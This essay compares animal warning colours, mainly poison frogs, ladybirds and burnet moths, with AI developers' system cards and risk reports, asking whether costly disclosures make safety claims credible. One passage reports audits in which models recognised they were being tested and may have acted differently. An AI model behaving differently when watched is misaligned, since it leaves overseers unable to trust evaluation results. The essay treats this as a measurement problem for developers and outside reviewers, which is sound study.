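# Can the Cost of Real Safety Work Make AI Developers' Safety Claims Credible? A Comparison with Animal Warning Colours

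## Warning colours, safety disclosures and the argument that links them

The strawberry poison frog, *Dendrobates pumilio*, is about an inch long (Smithsonian magazine, *How Do Tropical Frogs Get Their Stunning Colors?*) and lives in Nicaragua, Costa Rica and Panama. It is red with dark blue arms and legs over most of its range, but about fifteen differently coloured forms live in the Bocas del Toro islands of north-western Panama. Its skin contains alkaloids, which interfere with the nerve cells of animals that bite it. Maan and Cummings (2012), in *Poison Frog Colors Are Honest Signals of Toxicity, Particularly for Bird Predators*, measured the colour and toxicity of ten populations from those islands. The orange frogs of Isla Solarte were the most toxic and the most conspicuous.

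On 22 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a long technical document, the *System Card* (2026), about its new model Claude Opus 5.5. In the opening summary, Anthropic judges that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Neither the bird that meets the frog nor the official who reads the document can see the quality that matters. The bird sees orange skin but not the alkaloids, and the official sees a sentence but not the training runs and monitoring records behind it. The bird could find out by biting and the official by waiting for an accident, but both would prefer to avoid that. The frog's colour and poison also have different origins. Frogs inherit their colour and keep it when their diet changes, as Maan and Cummings report, whereas the alkaloids come from the small arthropods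 they eat. A frog raised on crickets would presumably look just as orange but carry far less poison.

The frog's warning colours signal a hidden danger, whereas the company's safety disclosures signal the absence of danger. This difference matters less than it may seem when judging whether to believe the signal, because in both cases the sender gains if the audience acts on it, and the audience cannot observe the hidden quality directly.

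### Terms from biology and economics

Biologists call the frog's strategy aposematism: the pairing of a defence, such as a toxin, with a noticeable signal that warns predators off. The strategy is common, and *Warning displays may function as honest signals of toxicity* (Blount, Speed and colleagues, 2008) lists wasps, sea slugs, coral snakes, puffer fish and skunks alongside the poison frogs. The animal that sends the signal is the signaller, and the predator that acts on it is the receiver. Neither term implies intention. The frog is orange because its ancestors survived more often when predators saw the colour and left them alone.

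Conspicuousness is how strongly a signal stands out to the receiver against its background, so it depends on who is looking. Maan and Cummings calculated it for birds, crabs and snakes, which have different sets of colour receptors, against tree bark, dead leaves and a living green leaf. By their calculation, a crab sees more colour contrast in the blue frogs than in the green ones, and a snake sees the reverse.

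In this literature, "honest" is a statistical term with two meanings, which White and Umbers (2021) distinguish in *Meta-analytic evidence for quantitative honesty in aposematic signals*. Qualitative honesty means the signal reliably shows that a defence is present, as when a brightly coloured frog is poisonous. Quantitative honesty means a stronger signal reliably goes with a stronger defence, so the brighter of two frogs is the more poisonous. A signal can be qualitatively honest without being quantitatively honest. The survey *Diversity in warning coloration* treats qualitative honesty as inherent in aposematism and quantitative honesty as something a given species may or may not show. Qualitative honesty is enough for a well-fed bird deciding whether to leave brightly coloured prey alone, but a bird hungry enough to put up with a mild poison needs quantitative honesty too.

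Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false. A written safety claim, taken on its own, is close to pure cheap talk. Anthropic's sentence about catastrophic harm would have taken no longer to type if the risk had been high. The sentence alone therefore gives readers little reason to believe it, though the ease of writing it is not evidence that it is false.

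### What developers publish

A safety disclosure is anything a developer publishes about the risks of its models or how it handles those risks. A safety claim is a statement in a disclosure that a model or practice is acceptably safe. A disclosure can contain hundreds of pages of test results but only a few safety claims.

The most familiar kind of disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes about a particular model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how a developer built, tested and deployed a system, including its limitations and the measures against its risks. The card for Opus 5.5 covers, among other topics, child safety, cyberattacks, covert influence campaigns and help with biological weapons.

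The card is based on the developer's safety framework, a standing policy on what the developer will test for and which abilities call for stronger protection. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, the company distinguishes models that could help someone make known weapons from models that could help someone make new ones. It judged that Opus 5.5 had reached the first level but not the second, and released it with the same biological safeguards it had used for an earlier model. The framework is mostly a promise about future conduct, and in the card the developer reports how it applied that promise to one model.

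Risk reports are newer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first, written as practice for duties it might later have under its framework. A risk report argues at length about the danger from all of a developer's models taken together, including, in some cases, models the public has never used. The misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, pervasive misalignment of a still unknown kind is very unlikely, and that the company has thought through enough of the ways things could go wrong. The "low" in the Opus 5.5 card refers back to this argument,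 so a reader who wants the grounds for it has to work through the claims in the report.

Public pledges are the loosest kind of safety disclosure. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) restates the company's charter commitment to develop advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit, and promises a yearly account of progress. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

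Developers also report to governments, and some of what they report never becomes public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes two such duties. A California law, SB 53, requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of the models they use internally and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a developer has used each model, including in building and testing other models. Neither text specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose or make public.

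### Who reads the disclosures, and why they cannot easily check them

Policymakers and regulators read disclosures to decide whether to step in, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a company's own board and safety staff also want assurance. Reporters read them for news. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) covered the August risk report through an unreleased model and a change in the overall rating from "very low" to "low". Independent commentators read in more detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has reviewed so many system cards that he now concentrates on what is new in each. As with the frogs, what stands out depends on who is looking, and most people may learn nothing about a 186-page argument except that one word of the rating changed.

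Few of these readers can check what they read. Simula's researchers compared the card for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depend variously on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets, and versions of the model that it does not offer to the public. The researchers found similar practices across the industry, and they credited Anthropic with giving more information than its competitors on two of the points they compared. Outsiders cannot run even a rough test of a model that a company uses only internally, such as the "Model 2" in the Axios story.

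One remedy is the third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests models or checks safety claims. METR, a research group that does both, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, that their review was relatively lightweight, and that Anthropic had the right to redact it or block its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic looked over the review. The reviewers expect different terms in future. But this time they were much better able to test whether the report's argument held together than whether its facts were right.

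A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is a difficulty for the developer as well as for outside readers. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In automated audits, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored the evidence that awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice. The score was high enough to count in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5. The system card, cheema objects, gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

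So readers have to rely on the wording, which comes in grades. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues put the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September Anthropic was describing the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", and explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The company is attempting something like quantitative honesty, in which a stronger reassurance is supposed to go with a smaller risk. People outside the company can see each change in wording, but they can't see whether the risk changed with it, or by how much.

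### The argument in four steps

Predators face the same obstacle, yet many avoid brightly coloured prey, mostly with good reason. This suggests a way that safety disclosures could become more credible.

1. Conspicuousness tracks toxicity: across studies, the more conspicuous animals tend to be the more toxic ones.
2. It does so because faking costs the undefended more.
3. Some safety disclosures carry, or could carry, costs of that kind.
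4. Such disclosures therefore deserve belief.

Step 1 is an observation, which White and Umbers support with a moderate positive correlation. Step 2 explains it. Bright colour draws predators' attention, and in the usual account, given by Blount and colleagues, the signal is reliable because only well-defended animals can withstand that attention. Maan and Cummings suggest that this could be a matter of degree, with less toxic frogs still drawing attention with a bright colour but getting less protection from it. This difference is called differential cost, meaning how much more a dishonest signaller loses than an honest one by giving the same signal.

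The argument depends most on step 2, because the comparison applies to developers only if the cost of faking is what makes the frogs' colours reliable. Suppose instead that bright frogs were toxic for another reason, for example because one kind of food supplied both the pigment and the poison. The correlation would be just as strong, and a bird could rely on it just as well, but we could not apply the explanation to companies, because their statements and safety practices have no such common source.

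Step 3 applies the argument to AI developers. A developer might let an outside evaluator search its incident records and publish whatever turns up. If the developer has nothing to hide, it loses some staff time. If it has played down its incidents, it loses the same staff time and its false claim is exposed, so a dishonest developer loses more by making the same offer.

Costs to a developer fall into two groups. An up-front cost is what it spends or forgoes whether or not anyone later tests its claim, such as the computing power it gives to safety research or the revenue it loses by delaying a release. A penalty cost is what it loses only if someone finds the claim to be false, such as a fine. Step 3 includes the words "or could carry" because a disclosure that costs little to fake today might cost a lot to fake under a different law or contract.

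If the first three steps hold, the fourth follows for those disclosures. A reader who knows that a developer with poor safety could not afford a certain disclosure can infer something about a developer's safety from seeing it, without examining the model. The inference does not extend to the same company's statements that cost it nothing to make.

Neither Blount and colleagues, who wrote about prey, nor Charnock and colleagues, who wrote about companies, compare warning colours with safety disclosures. That comparison is a conjecture, and its premises need testing one at a time. The following sections test steps 1 to 3, beginning with how closely colour and poison correlate in the animals that biologists have measured.

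## How closely warning colour tracks toxicity

Step 1 of the argument is that more conspicuous animals are, on average, more toxic, but results differ between studies. Among poison frogs alone, biologists have reported positive correlations, negative correlations and, in a 1967 paper, no correlation. The best single piece of evidence is therefore the meta-analysis by White and Umbers, which pooled the results of earlier studies.

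### The average across 24 studies

White and Umbers searched two large databases for papers on warning colours and toxicity published up to July 2020. After removing duplicates, they had 735 studies from the search. They used 24 studies in total, including three from the reference lists of other papers. A study qualified if it measured chemical defence on a continuous scale and related it to the animals' appearance, or if it contained enough data for White and Umbers to do so themselves. They accepted preprints and theses but excluded studies of artificial prey and known Batesian mimics, which are harmless animals that copy the colours of a defended species.

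In these studies, researchers measured defence in one of two ways. Some measured the amount, concentration or variety of particular chemicals, such as alkaloids. Others gave extracts of the animal to water fleas or mice and recorded deaths or signs of irritation. White and Umbers distinguished six features of appearance: hue, saturation (how rich the colour is), brightness, the size of the markings, contrast within the pattern and contrast with the background. Most of the 24 studies reported several results, giving 127 correlations in total.

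The average correlation was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that toxicity rose in perfect step with the colour signal, 0 that there was no such trend, and −1 that toxicity fell in perfect step as the signal grew stronger. In the text of the paper the 0.34 is on a scale called Fisher's z, which makes correlations easier to average, and it converts to an ordinary correlation coefficient, r, of about 0.33. (A table in the paper lists 0.34 as r itself, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

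Squaring r gives the share of the variation in toxicity among the animals that a straight-line relationship with colour accounts for. Here that is about 11%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained by such a relationship.

If brightness and toxicity are both normally distributed with correlation r, the brighter of two randomly chosen animals has a 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π chance of being the more toxic. That comes to about 61%, compared with 50% by chance, and the ends of the confidence interval give roughly 56% and 65%. On the same assumptions, an animal two standard deviations brighter than average, which puts it in the top 2% or so, still has about a one in four chance of being less toxic than average. These odds are only a rough guide, because real toxin levels may be far from normally distributed.

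White and Umbers also split the correlations by whether the researchers had compared individuals in one population, averages of different populations, or averages of different species. The last column of the table below applies the same betting formula to each group.

| Comparison among | Correlations | Mean r | 95% interval | Chance that the brighter is the more toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 74 | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 59% |
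| Populations | 19 | 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 59% |
| Species | 34 | 0.47 | 0.18 to 0.68 | 66% |

The correlation between warning colour and toxicity appears strongest in comparisons between species, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. The mean correlation was 0.42 for amphibians, 0.25 for insects and 0.54 for gastropods, the group that includes sea slugs. The gastropod mean came from only five correlations, and its interval included zero.

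About 70% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences rather than sampling error (heterogeneity was 0.70), and White and Umbers could not explain most of those differences. The average of 0.34 therefore covers cases in which the relationship may be strong, absent or reversed, so it is a poor guide to any one species.

White and Umbers ignored the sign of the correlations for hue, because hue has no natural "more" or "less". This may have made the average too high, since ignoring signs can only raise a mean. When they kept the signs, the mean for hue fell from 0.36 to 0.21 and its interval extended below zero. The effect on the overall average is probably small, because hue supplied only 15 of the 127 correlations and the other five features averaged between 0.27 and 0.40 with their signs kept.

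A more troubling detail is that two studies White and Umbers cite in their introduction are missing from their list of 24, and they give no reason. Wang's 2011 frog study found a negative correlation, and the 1967 study found none. Both compared populations, the level with the fewest data, where the interval already starts at 0.02. Adding one strongly negative study might take the lower end below zero.

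However, measurements of colour and toxicity are both noisy, and noise usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The mean was 0.51 in studies that tested extracts on living animals and 0.26 in studies that measured the chemicals. This difference would make sense if chemical measurements are a poorer guide to how harmful an animal is, though these intervals overlap too. White and Umbers also checked for signs that weak or negative results had gone unpublished and found none.

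### Ladybirds, poison frogs and burnet moths

Ladybirds supply some of the best evidence that warning colour tracks toxicity. Arenas, Walter and Stevens (2015) compared five species in *Signal honesty and predation risk among a closely related group*. They measured toxicity by counting how many water fleas died after three hours in ladybird extracts of seven strengths, and calculated how much each beetle would stand out to a bird against its usual background. The species with more colour contrast were generally more toxic, and within a species the beetles with richer colours were more toxic. Contrast in lightness did not predict toxicity. *Colour pattern polymorphism and chemical defence in Harmonia axyridis* similarly reports that among the paler forms of the harlequin ladybird, individuals with more orange on their wing cases carry more of their main alkaloid.

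The one exception among the five species was the orange ladybird, which was the most toxic but did not have the most contrast. Arenas and colleagues suggest that it may not need a stronger signal because it usually sits on the undersides of leaves, where birds are less likely to see it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

They did test whether birds act on the colours. They pinned 750 paper ladybirds to leaves, coloured to match the five species as birds see them, and checked them over 48 hours. All the models were the same size and equally edible. Birds attacked 50 of them, and attacked the less conspicuous models more. They attacked the brown models, which represented the barely toxic larch ladybird, more than the red and yellow ones.

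The details fit qualitative honesty better than quantitative honesty, though. Red, orange and yellow models survived about equally well, even though orange represented the most toxic species and yellow the least toxic of the warning-coloured ones. Birds also attacked black models more than yellow ones, although the black pine ladybird is more toxic than the yellow 14-spot. With only 50 attacks, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the bright colours. Still, it suggests that the birds followed a rough rule of avoiding conspicuous models and did not treat a brighter colour as a sign of a stronger poison.

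Whether more conspicuous frogs are more toxic depends on the species. Maan and Cummings found a positive relationship between conspicuousness and toxicity across ten populations of the strawberry poison frog. *Predator perception of aposematic and cryptic color morphs in two Oophaga species* notes the opposite trend in *Oophaga granulifera*, a relative that many biologists now place in the same genus. According to *Aposematic signalling in prey-predator systems*, Wang found that the least conspicuous forms of *O. granulifera* were the most toxic and the most conspicuous forms the least toxic. Darst and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect when comparing different kinds of poison frog. A bird that learned from strawberry poison frogs to treat brighter frogs as more toxic would therefore misjudge *O. granulifera*.

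Dreher, Cummings and Pröhl (2015), in *An Analysis of Predator Selection to Affect Aposematic Coloration*, conclude that conspicuousness honestly indicates toxicity to birds. However, they relied on earlier studies for toxicity and did not measure it themselves, so the paper adds no independent support for a positive link. They set out 1,600 clay frogs, in four colours, in the habitat of each of six strawberry poison frog populations, and found more bird attacks where the live frogs were more conspicuous. This doesn't contradict the ladybird experiment. All four colours went out at every site, so the result concerns which sites were dangerous, and birds were as likely to attack clay frogs in the local colour as the others.

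Burnet moths are the clearest counterexample among insects. They fly by day, most have red spots on black wings, and they contain compounds that release cyanide. Briolat, Zagrobelny and colleagues (2018), in *Sex differences but no evidence of quantitative honesty in the warning signals*, collected caterpillars and pupae of the six-spot burnet at 12 sites in Britain, France and Denmark, then measured the wing colours and toxin levels of the 107 adults they reared. Among males, a population's average toxin level was not significantly related to its colour. Among females, more toxin went with smaller and lighter red markings, the reverse of what quantitative honesty predicts.

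In *No evidence of quantitative signal honesty across species of aposematic burnet moths*, the same team (Briolat, Zagrobelny and colleagues, 2018) compared 14 species of burnet moths and their relatives. They found few correlations between toxicity and wing markings, and those changed from year to year. Among the moths collected in 2015, the more toxic species had paler markings. That pattern was gone in the 2016 moths, and the more toxic species instead had a stronger contrast between light and dark on the wing. Five of the 14 species contributed only one or two moths each. When the researchers assumed that related species strongly resemble each other by descent, only the positive correlation in the 2016 males remained. This looks more like no relationship than a reversed one.

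The 24 studies in the meta-analysis include both burnet moth papers, the work on ladybirds by Arenas and colleagues, and the work on frogs by Maan and Cummings and by Darst. The average of 0.34 therefore already includes their results, and only Wang's frog study would add new data.

### Studies since 2021

Newer results are mixed. The largest positive one comes from *Are Toxic Butterflies More Easily Detected by Human ‘Predators’?* (Erickson, McLean and Herberstein, 2026), which measured conspicuousness with an online game. More than 1,700 players searched for pictures of 61 Australian butterfly species against natural backgrounds, and the researchers tested the butterflies' toxicity on water fleas. Species were more toxic if players were faster to spot the upper sides of their open wings. An increase of one standard deviation in speed went with about 23% higher odds that a water flea died.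 The researchers found no such relationship for the undersides of the wings.

Detection times accounted for about a quarter of the variation in toxicity. That would correspond to an r of about 0.5, close to the meta-analysis's figure for species, but the statistical models differ, so the comparison is approximate. Some toxic butterflies were still hard to find, and human players cannot see the ultraviolet markings that many birds can.

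*Contextually conspicuous species are more likely to be venomous* (Duclaux, Dugon and Healy, 2026) found a different pattern in snakes. The researchers used five photographs of each of 458 species to measure how far a snake's colours differ from its surroundings. Venomous species stood out more than non-venomous ones, even when the researchers excluded 15 known mimics. The difference was small, 0.023 on a scale where species ranged from 0.03 to 0.81. Among the 88 species with data on venom strength, more conspicuous snakes did not have stronger venom. Conspicuousness was also not linked to how painful a bite is. Snakes therefore show some qualitative honesty but not quantitative honesty. But snakes also use venom to hunt, so its strength may be a poor measure of defence.

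Recent evidence from within single species is weaker still. For *The price of defence* (2023), Blount, Rowland and colleagues raised monarch butterflies on four kinds of milkweed, the plants from which monarchs get their toxins. Across about 40 butterflies, those with more toxin were no more conspicuous overall. Males with more toxin had more conspicuous wings when they had little oxidative damage, a kind of chemical damage to the body's tissues, and less conspicuous wings when they had a lot. In females, toxin levels were unrelated to conspicuousness.

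Aslam, Nedvěd and Sloggett (2024), in *Intraspecific Variation in the Alkaloids of Adalia decempunctata (Coleoptera, Coccinellidae)*, compared three colour forms of the ten-spot ladybird. The difference in alkaloids fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the sample, 17 pairs of beetles with only one male of the darkest form, was too small to be conclusive. Binns, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual differences in defensive strategies*, found that female red-necked wasp moths have more orange on their wings than males but are no more toxic to water fleas. They did not test whether individual moths with more orange were more toxic, which would have been a more useful comparison here.

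These studies give little reason to revise the average up or down. The butterfly results support it but the snake results do not, and the studies within species are mostly too small to provide strong evidence. Part of the disagreement may come from treating a colour pattern as a single signal. *Chemical defences indicate bold colour patterns with reduced variability in aposematic nudibranchs*, a study of sea slugs, raises the possibility that some features of a pattern show whether the animal has a defence, while others show how strong it is.

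### Cause, mimics and single animals

Even a much higher correlation would not establish its cause. White and Umbers discuss several mechanisms that could produce a correlation, including competition within the animal for the resources needed to make pigment and poison, and cautious sampling by predators. The average correlation they report is consistent with more than one of these mechanisms, so step 2 could be false even if step 1 is true.

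The correlation also doesn't show that any particular bright animal is toxic. White and Umbers reasonably left out known mimics, since they wanted to know whether defended animals signal the strength of their defence, but the 61% therefore comes from a sample without the most obvious fakes. For a bird in a forest full of harmless mimics, bright colour is a less reliable sign of toxicity, and the more common the mimics are, the less reliable it is. The toxicity scores are also somewhat uncertain. White and Umbers note that nobody has tested how well deaths among water fleas, or recovery times in mice, match the reactions of real predators.

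Brighter animals therefore tend to be more toxic, but the tendency is moderate and has exceptions, some of them among close relatives of the species that fit it best. Step 1 holds in that form. Even a perfect correlation in frogs would not show whether AI developers that disclose more are also safer, which has to be tested with data on developers.

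## What keeps warning colours honest

A mildly toxic frog with brilliant skin would look more dangerous than it is, so birds would presumably attack it less often. According to step 2 of the argument, such frogs are uncommon because faking harms a poorly defended animal more than honest signalling harms a well defended one. White and Umbers regard two mechanisms as promising explanations for the correlation in their meta-analysis. Predators may taste conspicuous prey cautiously and release the toxic ones, or the animal may need the same scarce resource for both pigment and poison. Either mechanism would penalise bluffing, but biologists have tested both much less than one might expect for such a familiar idea.

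### Cautious sampling by predators

A bird that catches a bright insect can taste it and drop it without swallowing it. The zoologist Tim Guilford called this "go-slow" behaviour in 1994. If bright prey are usually well defended, a predator benefits from handling them gently, which gives the toxic ones a chance to survive.

This could keep colours honest, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose bright colour doubles the number of attacks in an insect's lifetime, from five to ten, but makes birds more careful. For a very toxic insect, the risk of dying in each attack might fall from 20% to 5%, which raises its chance of surviving all the attacks from 33% to 60%. A mildly toxic insect gains less from careful handling, because the bird often eats it after tasting it. If its risk per attack falls only from 50% to 40%, its chance of surviving them all drops from about 3% to 0.6%.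 The same colour therefore helps the very toxic insect and harms the mildly toxic one, which is the differential cost that step 2 requires.

This explanation is partly circular. Birds are careful with bright prey because such prey tend to be toxic, but that tendency itself results from the birds' caution. This loop can sustain itself once it exists, but something else has to start it.

When White and Umbers reviewed the evidence in 2021, nobody had run a dedicated test of the whole mechanism. Researchers had shown that common predators can reject prey by taste and tell visual signals apart, and that colour and bad taste together make rejection more likely. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues, 2022) then tested one prediction in the field, that birds should taste and reject the most prey when colour is the poorest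 guide to what is edible.

The researchers worked in twelve parks, six in Nanning in southern China and six in Kyoto. After training birds for four days with harmless mealworms, they put out 100 mealworms a day in each park on plastic squares of one colour. The share of these that were harmless varied by park from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points, and the rest contained bitter quinine. As a control, they put another 100 mealworms, all harmless, on squares of a different colour. If a share m of the mealworms on one colour is harmless, a bird's uncertainty about any one of them is proportional to m(1 − m), which is zero when they are all alike and greatest when half are harmless.

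Largely as predicted, birds in both cities tasted and abandoned the most mealworms where 40% or 60% were harmless. On average, they abandoned 11% of the mealworms on the mixed colour in Nanning and 14% in Kyoto, compared with about 1% and 5.5% of the controls. In Kyoto, the share of attacked mealworms that birds abandoned also peaked at the middle proportions. In Nanning, that share was highest where every mealworm was bitter, as one would expect if birds tasted everything and dropped whatever was bitter.

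Each city had only one park for each mixture, so a difference between mixtures could be a difference between parks. In Kyoto, rejection of the control mealworms also varied between parks, although all the controls were harmless. A more basic problem is that a bird that "rejected" a mealworm had typically punctured its body, pulled off its head or eaten part of it. He and colleagues therefore have good evidence that birds sample cautiously when they are unsure, but not that toxic prey survive the sampling, which the mechanism requires.

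Predators can also be cautious without using colour. Kaczmarski, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2023), in *Increasingly cautious sampling, not the black colouration of unpalatable prey*, conclude that fish learned to avoid bad-tasting prey by sampling it more and more carefully rather than by its black colour. In such a case, cautious tasting would protect the toxic prey but would not make colour a reliable sign of toxicity.

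### Competition for a resource inside the animal

For a long time, theory suggested that warning colours would not be quantitatively honest. A very toxic animal is likely to survive an attack, so it needs a warning less and can avoid the attention that bright colour attracts. Blount and colleagues showed that this prediction can reverse if colour and toxin draw on the same supply of resources.

In their model, each animal receives R units of some resource for life. It spends a share A on colour and the rest on toxin, so it has AR units of colour and (1 − A)R units of toxin. Three things then determine whether it survives. Brighter animals meet predators more often. The chance that a predator attacks an animal it has met falls as the average toxicity of the whole population rises, and is the same for every animal. Finally, the chance that an attack is fatal is

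0.01 + 0.99 × exp(−0.1 × AR × (1 − A)R)

Because this formula multiplies colour by toxin, neither protects the animal without the other. If an animal divides ten units evenly between them, the product is 25, the exponent is −2.5, and the chance that an attack kills it is about 0.09. If it puts all ten into either one, the product is zero and every attack kills it. The added risk from being noticed is small by comparison. With the paper's default settings, an animal with five units of colour meets predators only about 10% more often than one with none.

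Blount and colleagues started their simulations with equal numbers of animals for each possible split of resource between brightness and toxicity, then let the populations evolve until they settled. When resource levels ranged from 2 to 10, animals with more resource ended up both brighter and more toxic.

The equations also show how much bluffing raises an animal's risk of dying in an attack. An animal with five units does best by putting about 2.4 of them into colour, and it then dies in 54% of attacks. To look as bright as an animal with ten units, it would have to put 4.9 of its five units into colour. That would leave it almost no toxin, and it would die in about 95% of attacks.

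The table extends this calculation to animals with more resources, listing the split that gives the best survival at each resource level under the same default settings.

| Resource (R) | Spent on colour | Spent on toxin | Chance that an attack is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 4.4 | 20.6 | 0.010 |

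In Blount and colleagues' model, colour and toxin rise together until an animal has about 15 units of resources. Beyond that, more toxic animals are duller. The chance of death cannot fall below 0.01, and an animal with abundant resources gets very close to that floor with only a little colour. More colour would attract more attention and add almost no protection. Abundant resources are therefore one of two conditions under which the positive correlation disappears.

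They also lose it if predators judge colour and toxin separately. The formula then adds the two amounts instead of multiplying them, and the chance of death becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × exp(−0.1 × R). For an animal with ten units that is 0.37, however it divides them. Since colour still attracts attention, the best strategy is to put everything into toxin. Blount and colleagues think this case is implausible, partly because warning colours are so common in nature. But many biologists think the main effect of bright colours is to make predators less likely to attack, and in the model an animal's own colour never does this. That effect could make warning colours common even if predators do judge colour and toxin separately.

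The model can explain both the positive and the negative correlations that biologists have found in poison frogs if we assume that resources are scarce in one case and plentiful in the other. This makes it hard to refute unless somebody measures the resource. Blount and colleagues also acknowledge that their scaling of the costs and benefits of colour is somewhat arbitrary. The numbers in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real animal.

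### Tests on butterflies, bugs and moths

The resource could be energy, but Blount and colleagues think a better candidate is antioxidants, which neutralise reactive chemicals before they damage the body's tissues. Many animal pigments can act as antioxidants, and many of the plant poisons that insects store can cause this kind of damage. An insect that puts such pigments into its wings may therefore have fewer left to protect it from its own poison.

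Blount and colleagues' 2023 experiment on monarch butterflies supported some of this idea's predictions. Butterflies that had stored more toxin had more oxidative damage. In males, conspicuousness rose with toxin only when damage was low, which fits the idea that only an animal in good condition can maintain both defences. Other predictions failed. The species of milkweed that the caterpillars ate strongly affected how much toxin they stored but had no detectable effect on damage, and the two measures of antioxidant defence were unrelated to toxin levels.

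The pattern did not appear in females. In earlier work on ladybirds, the same research group had found the opposite, with females more affected by a shortage of resources and so more likely to signal honestly. Blount and colleagues suggest that male monarchs may suffer more from their colours because they are more active and so easier for predators to detect. Alternatively, the experiment could easily have missed an effect in females, since the statistics imply a sample of about 25 males and only 14 females.

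The caterpillars also ate whole plants, which differ in nutrients as well as poisons. In *Antioxidant availability trades off with warning signals and toxin sequestration*, Heyworth, Pokharel and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by raising large milkweed bugs, which are orange and black, on artificial diets that differed only in the dose of two milkweed-type toxins. They measured toxin and antioxidants in 183 of the bugs. Bugs that stored more toxin had less of the antioxidant glutathione, and bugs with less glutathione had duller orange patches.

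Those are two links of the proposed chain, but the association between toxin and glutathione was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and glutathione was one of three chemical markers that Heyworth and colleagues tested. More toxic bugs had neither brighter nor duller orange patches. The researchers had also expected the relationship between toxin and colour to depend on a bug's antioxidant levels, as it had depended on damage in the male monarchs. They did not find this for any measure of colour, and they describe their support for the mechanism as tentative.

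An experiment on wood tiger moths is harder to reconcile with the model. Burdfield-Steel, Ottocento and colleagues (2025), in *Honest signalling in predator–prey interactions*, varied the moths' diet during development and tested their defensive fluid and red hindwings on birds. Females on a high-protein diet produced worse-tasting fluid than females on a low-protein diet. A low-protein diet also weakened the warning colour, but by too little for birds to perceive. On the high-protein diet, moths with stronger colours were also more distasteful, but on a natural diet there was no such correlation. In the model, however, scarcity keeps colours honest. The high-protein moths may still have been short of whatever resource matters, since nobody knows where a moth's diet would fall on the scale of R. The experiment does support the more general idea that resources can change how reliable a warning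 colour is.

The model also requires toxins to be a burden on the animal, and for many insects they may not be. *Condition dependence in biosynthesized chemical defenses* (Mattila, Jiggins and Saastamoinen, 2022) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 22 plant-eating insect species, in which storing ready-made plant toxins often seemed to go with better growth and survival. Making toxins from scratch appeared to be more of a burden. In the paper's own experiment, on *Heliconius* butterflies that make cyanide compounds, the more toxic individuals developed faster and were heavier as adults. Perhaps those butterflies were in better condition and had more resources for both growth and toxins. Mattila and colleagues did not analyse wing colour, so we don't know whether the more toxic butterflies were also brighter.

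These experiments make competition for antioxidants a reasonable hypothesis for some insects, but they are far from explaining a correlation that spans frogs, beetles and perhaps sea slugs. Strawberry poison frogs keep their colour when their diet changes, so it is hard to see how an individual frog could be trading pigment for poison.

### The objection that warning colours need not be expensive

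The biologist Amotz Zahavi coined the term "handicap" for a signal that is reliable because producing it uses a lot of resources. In 1993 Guilford and Marian Stamp Dawkins, a specialist in animal behaviour, argued that warning colours are not handicaps. In their view, bright colours evolved because predators easily notice them, learn what they mean and remember them, and any waste in producing the colours is irrelevant. In Heyworth and colleagues' summary, Guilford and Dawkins also objected that it is unclear whether warning colours use up anything an animal needs for its chemical defences.

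Guilford and Dawkins proposed that warning colours are conventional signals, meaning that predators learn what a colour stands for, much as drivers learn the meaning of a red light. This explains some facts that the handicap theory does not, such as why different toxic species often share a pattern. Sharing a pattern makes sense if predators extend what they have learned from one species to others that look similar. If reliability came only from the cost of being conspicuous, the species would need to be about equally conspicuous but would have no reason to look alike.

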